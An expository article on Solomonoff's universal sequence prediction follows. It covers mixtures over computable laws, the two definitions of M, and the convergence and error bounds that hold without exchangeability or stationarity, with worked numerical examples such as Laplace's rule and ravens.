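# Universal sequence prediction: convergence without exchangeability or stationarity, and where the guarantee stops

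## The prediction problem and Solomonoff's mixture over computable laws

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1960 and developed it in 1964. The method starts with every probability law that a computer program can express, gives more weight to laws with shorter programs, and reweights them all by Bayes' rule as symbols arrive. No program can do this exactly, so the method is an ideal rather than a practical tool. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its predictions converge to those of the true law whenever that law is computable.

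The theorem holds even for data with no symmetry and no stable frequencies. But it covers only the sequence that actually occurs, which becomes a serious restriction when the predictor is also an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

### One sequence, seen once

The prediction problem is to assign a probability to the next symbol of a sequence, given its first t symbols. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives as examples the chance of rain tomorrow given the weather so far, the next number after 1, 4, 9, 16, tomorrow's share prices, and the chance that the sun fails to rise. Classification can be put in the same form by alternating cases with their labels and predicting the label that follows the newest case. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that every problem of inductive inference can be converted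 to this form, and that good forecasts are enough for making decisions, even if the predictor doesn't identify the right theory.

The prediction problem goes back to the Dartmouth meeting. In *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Gács and Vitányi (2011) recount that John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought any mathematical problem could be put in the form "given a machine and a desired output, find the input". Solomonoff offered the problem of continuing a sequence as a counterexample.

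Predicting a sequence is hard because the sequence happens only once. A statistician normally estimates the probability of an outcome by repeating the trial, but nobody can rerun the history of a share price. The past of a single sequence is evidence about its future only under some assumption that connects the two, and theories of prediction differ in which assumption they make.

Some notation makes this exact. Take sequences of 0s and 1s. A law μ gives each finite string x a probability μ(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because a sequence that begins with x must go on with either 0 or 1. The probability that symbol b comes next after x is then

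μ(b|x) = μ(xb) / μ(x).

Somebody who knew the true law μ could do no better than to announce these conditional probabilities. The predictor does not know μ and has to put something in its place. (In much of the literature the word for such a law is "environment".)

### Exchangeable and stationary laws

The two classical assumptions, exchangeability and stationarity, are both symmetries. A law is exchangeable if every reordering of the same observations is equally probable. For tosses of a coin of unknown bias, for example, heads-heads-tails is as probable as tails-heads-heads, because the probability depends only on the number of heads and tails. De Finetti's theorem states that every exchangeable law for an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is a mixture of coin-tossing laws, as if someone had drawn a bias at random once and then tossed a coin with that bias forever.

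So under exchangeability the predictor has only a bias to learn. Bayes treated all biases as equally likely beforehand, and Laplace derived from this that after n tosses with k heads, the next toss is heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Hutter reports that Laplace applied this rule to 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, which gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun won't rise tomorrow.

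A law is stationary if the probabilities of patterns do not depend on when one starts to look. In a place with no seasons and a steady climate, for example, wet and dry days might be equally common, and each day might repeat the previous day's weather with probability 0.8. Two wet days followed by two dry ones then have probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064, while wet, dry, wet, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. Both patterns have two wet and two dry days, but the first is sixteen times as likely, so the law is not exchangeable. It is still stationary, because each pattern is as likely to start this week as next. Every exchangeable law over infinite sequences is also stationary. For stationary laws, the ergodic theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, the frequency of each pattern along the sequence settles to a limit, so one long record can be used in place of many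 repeated trials.

Many easily predicted sequences fall outside both classes. One example is a single 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of 1s never settles, because it drops to one third at the end of each block of 0s and rises above two thirds at the end of each block of 1s. Counting frequencies therefore doesn't work, though most people would see the rule after a few blocks. Gács and Vitányi give a mixed example, with the binary digits of π in the even places and random bits in the odd ones. A good predictor should eventually assign probability 1/2 to each bit in the odd places and close to 1 to the correct digit in the even ones.

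### Mixtures and posterior weights

Bayesian prediction offers a way to handle such sequences. Take a finite or countably infinite class of candidate laws, and give each law ν in it a positive weight w(ν), so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture of the class is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

and the predictor uses ξ(b|x) = ξ(xb)/ξ(x) in place of the unknown μ(b|x). Bayes' rule turns the starting weights into posterior weights after the string x:

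w(ν|x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x).

The forecast ξ(b|x) is the average of the candidates' own forecasts ν(b|x) under these posterior weights.

Two candidates are enough to show it at work. Let the first be a fair coin, with weight 0.9, and the second the law that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without fail, with weight 0.1. The observed string is 0101. The fair coin gives it probability 1/16 and the alternating law gives it probability 1, so

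ξ(0101) = 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15625.

The posterior weight of the alternating law is 0.1/0.15625 = 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for the coin. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. Before any data, the mixture assigned probability 0.55 to a first symbol of 0. If the string keeps alternating through ten symbols, the weight of the alternating law exceeds 0.99. A single break in the pattern reduces that weight to zero, and from then on the mixture predicts exactly as the fair coin does.

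On the same string 0101, Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 1/2, and its forecast stays at or near 1/2 however long the alternation lasts. Its mixture contains only coins, so the order of the symbols cannot affect the forecast. The two-law mixture did better because one of its members is neither exchangeable nor stationary. Bayes' rule permits such members because it uses only the probability that each candidate gives to the observed string. The mixture also gives every string at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives it. This property is called dominance, and the convergence proof uses it.

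We still have to choose the class and the weights. The class should contain the true law, which is a reason to make it large. The principle of indifference gives every law the same weight. This works for a finite class but not for an infinite list, where equal positive weights add up to infinity. Solomonoff proposed including every law that a program can compute and giving less weight to laws with longer programs. Hutter describes this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data with Occam's preference for the simplest one.

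### Program length as a measure of simplicity

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with fixed rules and an unlimited memory tape. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other once it has read a description of it, much as one laptop can run many different programs. We fix one universal machine and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s, chosen so that no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on form a code of this kind. If each program gets the number 2^(−length), the numbers add up to at most 1 (in the example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). This is Kraft's inequality, and it lets us use these numbers as weights on the programs.

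The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. No program for a typical record of a million coin tosses is much shorter than the record itself. K is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, though Gács and Vitányi credit Solomonoff with discovering it earlier, as a by-product of his work on prediction. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, but this dependence matters when comparing different universal priors.

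The same measure applies to laws. A law μ is computable if some program, given a string x and a desired precision, returns μ(x) to within that precision, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program. The fair coin has a very small K(μ), because its program only has to return 2^(−length of x). The law that puts the digits of π in the even places and coin tosses in the odd ones needs a slightly longer program. A coin whose bias has a thousand arbitrary binary digits needs roughly a thousand more bits, since the program has to contain those digits. If the bias has infinitely many digits and no program generates them, the coin's law is not computable.

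Solomonoff's weighting sets w(μ) at about 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of program halves the starting weight. A law whose program is 20 bits longer than the fair coin's therefore starts with about a millionth of the coin's weight. If the law correctly predicts every symbol with certainty, its weight relative to the coin doubles with each symbol, and the two weights are about equal after 20 symbols.

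### Programs that stop printing

Solomonoff's mixture uses a class slightly wider than the computable laws. The class also includes objects whose probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one, because a program may print part of a sequence and then nothing more.

Suppose a device tosses a fair coin before each symbol, printing 1 on heads and stopping for ever on tails. Let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Then ν(1) = 1/2, ν(11) = 1/4 and ν(10) = 0. The probabilities of 11 and 10 add up to 1/4 less than ν(1), because the device prints a single 1 and then stops with probability 1/4. Such a ν is called a semimeasure, which means that ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every string x and that ν gives the empty string at most 1. A probability law has equality in both conditions.

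The other relaxation replaces computability with lower semicomputability. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce increasing estimates that converge to each of its values. The program need not show how close an estimate is. A standard example is the probability that a random program eventually halts. To estimate it, we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one halts. The total converges to the halting probability, but we can never tell whether some short program that is still running will halt later and raise it again. Every computable law is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so the wider class includes them all.

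### Two definitions of M

Solomonoff's mixture, M, has two standard definitions that look unrelated.

The first one uses a universal monotone machine. A monotone machine reads its input tape in one direction and cannot take back what it has printed, so that further input can only lengthen the output. Feed such a machine with the tosses of a fair coin. M(x) is the probability that what it prints begins with x. Since a particular input of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), this amounts to

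M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the shortest possible inputs p that make the machine print x or some extension of x ("shortest possible" in that no input in the sum contains a needless last bit). If a program of 300 bits prints the digits of π, it contributes 2^(−300) to M(x) for every x with which π begins, however long x may be. A random string of 10,000 bits gets its probability mostly from programs about as long as itself, and ends up with something near 2^(−10,000).

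In the second definition M is a mixture like ξ above, over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, with weights of about 2^(−K(ν)):

M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

The weights form a universal prior, meaning that every law in the class has positive weight. M is the best-known universal mixture.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that if the weights are lower semicomputable, the two constructions yield exactly the same class of functions, except for the value at the empty string. Earlier authors had shown only that each function of one kind is within a constant factor of each function of the other.

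One half of the proof is short. Every program for the universal machine that prints anything consists of a code word for some monotone machine T, followed by the input to T. If the program is generated by coin tosses, the first tosses pick T with probability 2^(−length of its code word), and the later tosses give T random input, which determines the probability distribution of its output. If T copies its input, the result is a fair coin. If T reads tosses in pairs and prints 1 only for two heads, the result is a coin with bias 1/4. If T ignores its input and prints the digits of π, the result is a deterministic law. Summing over all programs is therefore the same as summing over all machines, each weighted by the probability of its code word. The mathematician Leonid Levin proved that the output distributions of monotone machines fed with coin tosses are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

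To prove the other half, Wood and colleagues start from the weights of a mixture. They split each weight into powers of two, give each law code words of the matching lengths, and use these to build a universal machine whose coin-toss distribution is that mixture. The class of mixtures therefore matches the class of distributions M that universal machines produce. The mixture with weights of exactly 2^(−K(ν)) is the M of some universal machine, though not necessarily the one used to define K.

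The fair coin in the first definition is dispensable, though it may look like a hidden assumption of indifference between programs. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, showed that any computable source of random bits can replace the fair coin and still give the same class of functions from suitable universal machines, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability under that source. A preference for M therefore cannot rest on the fairness of the coin.

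Solomonoff's first papers don't state either definition in this clean form. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, dates the first report to February 1960, its revision to that November, and the two-part journal article to March and June 1964. In the 1960 report, Ray Solomonoff proposed a probability of 2^(−N) for a sequence whose shortest binary description has N digits, and added that alternative descriptions of the same sequence should also count. Taken literally, the rule of 2^(−n) for strings of length n fails, because there are 2^n strings of each length and the total is infinite. Gács and Vitányi report that Solomonoff first dealt with this by adding an ad hoc damping factor, and that the problem disappears on monotone machines.

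Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) set out four models of induction. One bases prior probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print the sequence. Solomonoff had strong heuristic arguments that three of the four models were equivalent, but few rigorous results. The article also contained a tentative version of the mixture over computable probabilities, which Levin's later work made rigorous.

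### Why the semimeasures stay in

It would be tidier to mix only proper probability laws. The obstacle is that nobody can write a program that lists them.

Suppose such a program existed. If we give the i-th law on its list the weight 2^(−i), the resulting mixture ξ is itself a computable law. We can then construct a sequence that ξ predicts badly. At each step, we compute ξ's probabilities for the next symbol accurately enough to find one that gets less than 0.6 (one of the two must get 0.5 or less), and add that symbol to the sequence. A program can follow this procedure, so the law that prints exactly this sequence is computable and is on the list, with some weight w. The mixture must then give every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least w. But the first n symbols have a probability below 0.6^n under ξ, which falls below w as n grows. This is a contradiction, so no such program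 exists. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, states the more general fact that no computable semimeasure dominates all the computable laws.

The argument does not apply to semimeasures, because they can be listed without any checking. Every monotone machine defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, even if it stops printing at some point, so it is enough to list the machines' descriptions. Removing the machines that stop would require a program that decides which machines print forever. This is a version of Turing's halting problem, which no program can solve. The defective entries therefore stay on the list, alongside all the computable laws.

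M has the same defect. Wood and colleagues prove that M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x) for every string x. For any program that prints x and continues, a slightly longer program runs it until it has printed as many symbols as x contains, then stops. The longer program contributes to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1).

One can repair the shortfall by rescaling the conditional probabilities of the possible next symbols, step by step, so that they add up to 1 at each string. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), a paper on an idealised agent that uses mixtures of this kind, gives the formula. If M gave 0 a conditional probability of 0.6 and 1 a conditional probability of 0.3, the rescaled values would be 2/3 and 1/3. However, the rescaled function is no longer lower semicomputable, as Hutter notes in the 2005 paper. Solomonoff thought rescaling was worth this loss. According to Gács and Vitányi,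 he welcomed the rest of Levin's formalism but disliked having a semimeasure as a predictor, and he kept up a long technical argument with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay in favour of rescaling.

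## Why the predictions converge without exchangeability or stationarity

At each step of a binary sequence, the true law μ gives some probability to the next symbol being 1, and M gives another. Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits how long these two numbers can stay apart. Square the difference at every step, add up the squares over the whole infinite sequence, and average the total over the sequences that μ may produce. If μ is computable, the result is at most

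(K(μ) ln 2) / 2,

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For a law with a 300-bit program the limit is 104. A forecast that was always off by 0.1 would add 0.01 per step and pass that limit after 10,400 steps, so M's forecasts can't stay off by 0.1, or by any other fixed amount, for ever.

Solomonoff published the theorem in 1978 and restated it in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008). Hutter simplified the proof in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* (2001), and it now needs only elementary probability and one small piece of calculus.

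### Dominance

M(x) is a weighted sum with no negative terms, so it is at least as large as the single term that belongs to μ:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every finite string x.

M dominates μ, meaning that M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) does not depend on x. If μ has a 10-bit program, M gives every string at least 1/1024 of the probability that μ gives it, however long the string is.

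Most pairs of laws have no such relation. Suppose the truth is a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9, and the predictor uses a fair coin. On a typical record of 100 tosses, the fair coin's probability is only about 10^(−16) of the true coin's, and the ratio keeps shrinking as the record grows, so no constant factor holds for all lengths. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that dominance is also called "grain of truth", a term from game theory. The name fits because the mixture contains the truth as one ingredient, however small.

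The inequality holds without a constant factor when the weights are exactly 2^(−K(ν)). If we define M by feeding coin tosses to a particular universal machine, the inequality holds up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. This adds a constant to the final bound (Hutter 2003, *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*). The rest of the proof works for any mixture ξ over any countable class, with the weight w(μ) in place of 2^(−K(μ)) and ln(1/w(μ)) in place of K(μ) ln 2.

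### One term for each step

Taking logarithms turns dominance into

ln( μ(x) / M(x) ) ≤ K(μ) ln 2

for every string x that μ can produce. Now let x be the first n symbols of a sequence drawn from μ, and take the expected value of the left-hand side. This expected value is the relative entropy of μ to M over n symbols, and we write it D(n). An average of numbers that never exceed K(μ) ln 2 can't exceed it either, so D(n) ≤ K(μ) ln 2 for every n.

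D(n) concerns whole strings, while the theorem concerns single forecasts. The chain rule of probability connects the two. The probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols:

μ(x₁x₂…xₙ) = μ(x₁) · μ(x₂|x₁) · … · μ(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁),

and M factors in the same way. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is a sum of n terms, one for each step. The term for step t is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that μ and M gave, just before step t, to the symbol that then occurred.

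The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms depend on one another. D(n) is therefore a sum of n expected values, one for each forecast. In classical statistics, splitting a quantity this way usually requires an assumption. For example, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances only if the terms are uncorrelated. Here the chain rule accounts for any dependence, because each factor is conditional on everything that came before. The decomposition holds whether today's weather depends on yesterday's or on the weather of the same date in every earlier year.

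At a given step, suppose μ gives probability y to the symbol 1 and M gives it z. The expected log ratio at that step is

y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

It is 0 when z = y and positive otherwise. With y = 0.9 and z = 0.5 it comes to 0.368.

### From relative entropy to squared error

The last ingredient is an inequality between two ways of measuring how far z is from y:

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

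For y = 0.9 and z = 0.5 the left-hand side is 0.32 and the right-hand side 0.368. To prove it in general, hold y fixed and let z vary. Both sides are 0 at z = y. The derivative with respect to z of the right-hand side minus the left is

(z − y) · ( 1/(z(1 − z)) − 4 ).

Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. So the difference between the two sides decreases as z rises to y and increases after that. Its minimum is 0, at z = y, which proves the inequality.

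Twice the expected total squared error over the first n steps is at most D(n), which is at most K(μ) ln 2. Dividing by 2 gives the bound in the theorem. The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound also holds for the infinite sum.

The total squared error along a sequence drawn from μ is non-negative and has a finite expected value, so it is finite with μ-probability 1. The squared errors can have a finite sum only if they shrink to 0, so M's forecasts converge to those of μ with μ-probability 1.

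M is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The actual sum therefore has M(0|x) where the formula above has 1 − z, and M(0|x) is smaller. A smaller denominator makes the logarithm larger, so the inequality still holds. (M may also give the empty string less than 1, which adds a non-negative constant to D(n) and so tightens the bound on the forecasting terms.) Solomonoff's theorem covered the rescaled version of M, and he credits Peter Gács with extending it to M itself. Solomonoff also notes that the rescaled version has a smaller bound, because rescaling raises the probability of strings and brings M closer to μ. This gave him a practical reason to prefer it, apart from his dislike of semimeasures as predictors.

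Hutter extended the binary theorem to larger alphabets by reducing each step to a prediction between two groups of symbols. One group contains the symbols to which μ gives more probability than M does, the other contains those to which it gives less, and each group is treated as a single symbol. Merging symbols this way cannot increase the relative entropy. Within a group, all the differences between μ and M have the same sign, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum. Applying the binary inequality to the two groups therefore shows that the squared errors, summed over every symbol and every step, have an expected total of at most K(μ) ln 2. In the binary case this is the same bound as before, since the squared errors on 0 and on 1 are equal and the sum includes both. Encoding each symbol as a block of bits and applying the binary theorem directly would not work, because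 that theorem lets the forecaster see each bit before predicting the next, while a forecaster of whole symbols has to predict the entire block before seeing any of it.

### The weight on the true law

None of these steps uses a symmetry of μ. Dominance holds for every string because of how we built M. The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The inequality between relative entropy and squared error concerns two numbers at a single step, and the convergence argument concerns sums of non-negative quantities. The proof never compares frequencies in different parts of the sequence, exchanges two observations, or assumes that the law at step 1,000 resembles the law at step 10. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) therefore states the result for any countable class, without assuming independence, limited memory or stationarity.

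The assumption that replaces symmetry is that μ has positive weight. The formula for posterior weights makes its role visible. Rearranged, it becomes

μ(x) / M(x) = w(μ|x) / w(μ).

The left-hand side is the ratio whose logarithm we have been summing. The relative entropy at each step is therefore the expected growth in the logarithm of μ's weight. Whenever M's forecast differs from μ's, the next symbol is on average evidence for μ. The weight starts at 2^(−K(μ)) and can't rise above 1, so its logarithm can grow by at most K(μ) ln 2 in total. M's total expected error, measured by relative entropy, has the same bound.

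The true law μ need not end up with all the weight. Another law may agree with μ from some point on and keep a share of the weight forever, and M's forecasts will still be correct. The theorem is only about forecasts, so M can satisfy it without identifying μ.

If w(μ) is 0, the bound ln(1/w(μ)) is infinite and the proof guarantees nothing. The weight stays at 0 under Bayes' rule, which updates a weight by multiplying it. Laplace's rule failed on the string 0101… because it is a mixture of coins, which gives no weight to the alternating law.

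Hutter explains that one function M can converge to every computable law, even though those laws contradict each other, because different laws produce different typical sequences. A history in which 90 per cent of the symbols are 1s, in no visible order, is typical of a coin with bias 0.9 and extremely improbable for a fair coin. After such a history, M's predictions are close to those of the biased coin. The theorem also weights each history by its probability under μ, so M's forecasts after histories that μ never produces don't enter the sum.

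### A coin with alternating blocks

Consider a coin whose bias changes in blocks. The probability of a 1 is 0.9 for the first toss, 0.1 for the next two, 0.9 for the next four, 0.1 for the next eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The tosses are independent, but their law is neither exchangeable nor stationary, because the probability of a 1 depends on the position in the sequence. The law is computable, because a short program can work out which block contains toss t.

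At the end of a long block, that block makes up about half of all the tosses so far, and together with the earlier blocks of the same bias it accounts for about two thirds. So after a block with bias 0.9 the overall frequency of 1s is close to

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.63,

and after a block with bias 0.1 it is close to 0.37. The frequency swings between these values for ever.

After many tosses, the forecast of Laplace's rule is nearly the frequency of 1s so far. During a 0.9 block it climbs from about 0.37 to 0.63, and then the next block begins and the true probability falls to 0.1. The squared error is about 0.28 at the start of each block and (0.9 − 0.63)², or about 0.07, at the end. It never stays below 0.07, and it averages 0.14 over a block. Always forecasting 1/2 would give a squared error of 0.16 at every toss, so counting the 1s improves the forecast only slightly. After twenty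 blocks, or 1,048,575 tosses, the total squared error of Laplace's rule is about 149,000.

Now take a mixture that gives the true law a weight of 2^(−10). Its expected total squared error is at most

(10 × 0.693) / 2 = 3.47

over all time. The figure of 10 bits is only for illustration, since the real length of the program depends on the universal machine. If the program has 100 bits, the bound is 34.7.

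A mixture of two laws shows where the error comes from. Let the fair coin have weight 1 − 2^(−10) and the alternating-block coin the remaining 2^(−10), and suppose the block coin generates the tosses. Each time a toss gives the symbol the block coin favours, the odds in favour of the block coin rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each time it gives the other symbol, they fall to a fifth. On average, the logarithm of the odds grows by 0.368 per toss. The block coin starts at odds of 1 to 1,023, so the logarithm must grow by ln 1,023, or 6.93, for the odds to become even, which takes about 19 tosses. Until then the mixture's forecast is near 1/2 and its squared error is at most 0.16 per toss, for a total of at most about 3. After that the block coin's weight quickly approaches 1, and the remaining error is small.

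Laplace's rule does badly here only because no coin with a fixed bias resembles the true source. It predicts the tosses of such a coin very well, and the same proof shows why. Solomonoff gives a version of the theorem in which the dominance factor may shrink with the length of the string. If a predictor gives every string of length n at least a fraction α(n) of its true probability, the expected total squared error over n steps is at most half of ln(1/α(n)). Let C be the number of strings of length n that contain k ones. Laplace's rule gives each of them the probability 1/((n + 1)C). A coin with a fixed bias also gives them all the same probability, which can't exceed 1/C because their probabilities sum to at most 1. The fraction α(n) is therefore at least 1/(n + 1). Over a million tosses of a coin with any fixed bias, even one that no program can compute, Laplace's rule has an expected total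 squared error of at most half of ln 1,000,001, or about 6.9.

### Deterministic sequences

When the law μ is deterministic, like the one that prints the digits of π, a simpler argument bounds the number of wrong guesses. At each step, let the predictor guess the symbol to which M gives the higher probability. If the guess is wrong, the symbol that did occur had a probability of at most 1/2, so M's probability for the string so far is at least halved. Correct guesses can lower this probability further but never raise it. By dominance, M's probability for the true string never falls below 2^(−K(μ)), since μ gives that string probability 1. It can therefore be halved at most K(μ) times, so the predictor makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses in the entire infinite sequence.

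On Section 1's doubling blocks (a single 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on), using Laplace's rule to guess the more frequent symbol gives wrong guesses for the first third of every long block, because the new symbol takes that long to become the majority. The blocks continue forever, so the mistakes never stop. If the rule for the blocks has a 100-bit program, the guesses based on M are wrong at most 100 times.

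Hutter shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that no better general bound exists. There are 2^k sequences that consist of k arbitrary bits followed by 0s forever. If each has weight 2^(−k), the bound allows k wrong guesses. For any method of guessing the first k bits, one of these sequences contradicts every guess, so the method makes k errors on it.

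A similar bound holds for the forecasts themselves. At each step, the probability M gives to the symbol that comes next falls short of 1 by some amount. Hutter proves that these shortfalls add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 over the whole sequence, or about 69 for a 100-bit program. In the proof, if the true symbol gets probability p, the shortfall is 1 − p, which is at most −ln p, and the sum of −ln p over all steps is −ln of M's probability for the string.

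### Wrong guesses on random data

When the source is random, even somebody who knows μ guesses wrongly again and again. The fair measure is then regret, the number of wrong guesses made with M minus the number made with μ. Hutter proved the first bounds of this kind, for binary sequences, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, and extended them to larger alphabets in 2001. Write E for the expected number of wrong guesses that the informed predictor makes in n steps. The predictor that uses M makes at most

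2D + 2√(E·D)

more, where D is the relative entropy, at most K(μ) ln 2. If E grows in proportion to n, the regret grows at most like the square root of n, and the two predictors have the same error rate in the long run.

The square root comes from steps where μ only slightly prefers one symbol. Only steps where the two predictors guess different symbols contribute to the regret. Suppose that at such a step μ gives its preferred symbol probability 1/2 + δ. Guessing the other symbol raises the chance of error by 2δ. M must have given the preferred symbol a probability of at most 1/2, or the guesses would have been the same, so its squared error at that step is at least δ². The expected sum of all the δ² is therefore at most D/2. If the guesses differ at Q steps on average, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the expected sum of the δ to √(Q·D/2), and the regret is at most twice that, √(2QD).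 When two guesses about a binary symbol differ, one of them is wrong, so Q is at most the expected total number of wrong guesses by the two predictors. Substituting this and solving for the regret gives the bound above.

For the alternating-block coin and a weight of 2^(−10), D is at most 6.93. The informed predictor guesses 10 per cent of the tosses wrong, which is about 104,900 errors in the first twenty blocks. By the general bound, the mixture makes at most about 1,720 more errors than that. Laplace's rule makes about 280,000 more errors than the informed predictor over the same tosses, because it guesses the less likely symbol through the first third of each block.

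The general bound is far from tight in this case. Here δ is always 0.4, so every step at which the mixture's guess differs from the informed one accounts for at least 0.16 of the total of 3.47. This can happen at most 22 times on average, and each time adds 0.8 expected errors, so the mixture makes at most about 17 extra errors in total. With biases of 0.51 and 0.49, the same total would allow up to 34,657 differing guesses, but each would add only 0.02 expected errors, or 693 in all. The guesses can differ for a long time only if the two symbols are almost equally likely. The square root is still necessary in general, because Hutter shows that for every predictor there are a class of laws and a true law within it on which the regret essentially reaches the bound.

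*Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) applies the bound to a betting game. A dealer has one die with two white and four black faces and another with four white and two black, and picks a die for each round by some fixed rule. The player pays $3 per round to bet on a colour and receives $5 if the guess is right. A player who knows the rule bets on the colour with four faces, wins two rounds in three on average, and makes an average profit of 33 cents per round. A player who doesn't know the rule can bet on the colour to which M assigns the higher probability. Hutter calculates that this player's expected profit is positive after at most about 330 × K(μ) ln 2 rounds, which is roughly 2,290 rounds for a 10-bit rule.

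The player has to bet on the more probable colour each time. Even a player who knows the rule loses an average of 22 cents per round by choosing colours at random with the right probabilities, for example white a third of the time when white has two faces. Such choices are wrong 4 times in 9, compared with 1 in 3 for bets on the more probable colour.

Often some errors are worse than others. Hutter gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in the sun and 0.3 in the rain, while sunglasses have a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain exceeds 1/8. The bound for such decisions has the same form as before, with the expected loss of the informed decision-maker in place of E, and it holds for any losses between 0 and 1. Hutter assumes that the decision does not affect the sequence,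 just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

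## How strong the agreement is, and how fast it comes

The error bounds above apply to predictions of one symbol at a time. A predictor can be almost perfect about the next symbol and still be completely wrong about questions that depend on later symbols too, such as whether a river will ever flood or whether a regularity has no exceptions.

### All ravens are black

Suppose that all ravens are black, and that we write down a 1 for each black raven we see and a 0 for any other. After n black ravens, Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being black. After 1,000 ravens this is 0.999, and it converges to 1, which is correct. The probability that the next m ravens are all black is a product of m such fractions, and most of it cancels:

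(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 1,000 black ravens, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 0.5 that the next 1,000 are all black, and 0.001 that the next million are. This probability goes to 0 as the number of future ravens grows. Under Laplace's rule, the hypothesis that all ravens are black has probability 0 before any data, and still has probability 0 after a million black ravens.

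M does better because it includes the program that prints 1s forever. The probability M assigns to a run of n ones falls as n grows, but never below that program's contribution, so it approaches a positive limit. This limit is M's prior probability that all ravens are black. The posterior probability is the limit divided by the probability of the run so far, so it approaches 1.

### Merging of opinions

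In the raven example the true law is deterministic. For random sequences we need a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It applies when every event to which the predictor ξ gives probability 0 also has μ-probability 0, a condition called absolute continuity. The result is strong merging, which means that with μ-probability 1 the largest difference between ξ(A|x) and μ(A|x) goes to 0 as the history x grows. The largest difference is taken over all events A, including events about the entire infinite future.

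Dominance (ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for some fixed w > 0) implies the condition. We can cover any event A about infinite sequences with finite beginnings whose total ξ-probability is as close as we like to ξ(A). The inequality therefore carries over from strings to events: ξ(A) ≥ w·μ(A), and if ξ(A) is 0, μ(A) is 0. M is only a semimeasure, but if we count "the output stops here" as one more possible outcome, its probabilities add up to 1 and the theorem applies. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that M merges strongly with every computable law.

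The reason lies in the ratio r(x) = ξ(x)/μ(x). If μ generates the sequence, the expected value of r after the next symbol is never more than its present value. A non-negative quantity with this property settles down to a finite limit with probability 1 (this is the martingale convergence theorem), and the condition of Blackwell and Dubins ensures that the limit is positive. Now let y be a continuation of x. Then

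ξ(y|x) / μ(y|x) = r(xy) / r(x).

Once r has nearly converged, the right-hand side is close to 1 for nearly all continuations y, however long they are. So ξ and μ assign nearly the same probabilities to events in the distant future, as well as to the next symbol.

The thesis applies this to a richer version of the raven problem, in which each observation is an object that may or may not be a raven and may or may not be black. The true law can be random in every respect except that it never produces a non-black raven. The probability M assigns to no such raven ever appearing still goes to 1.

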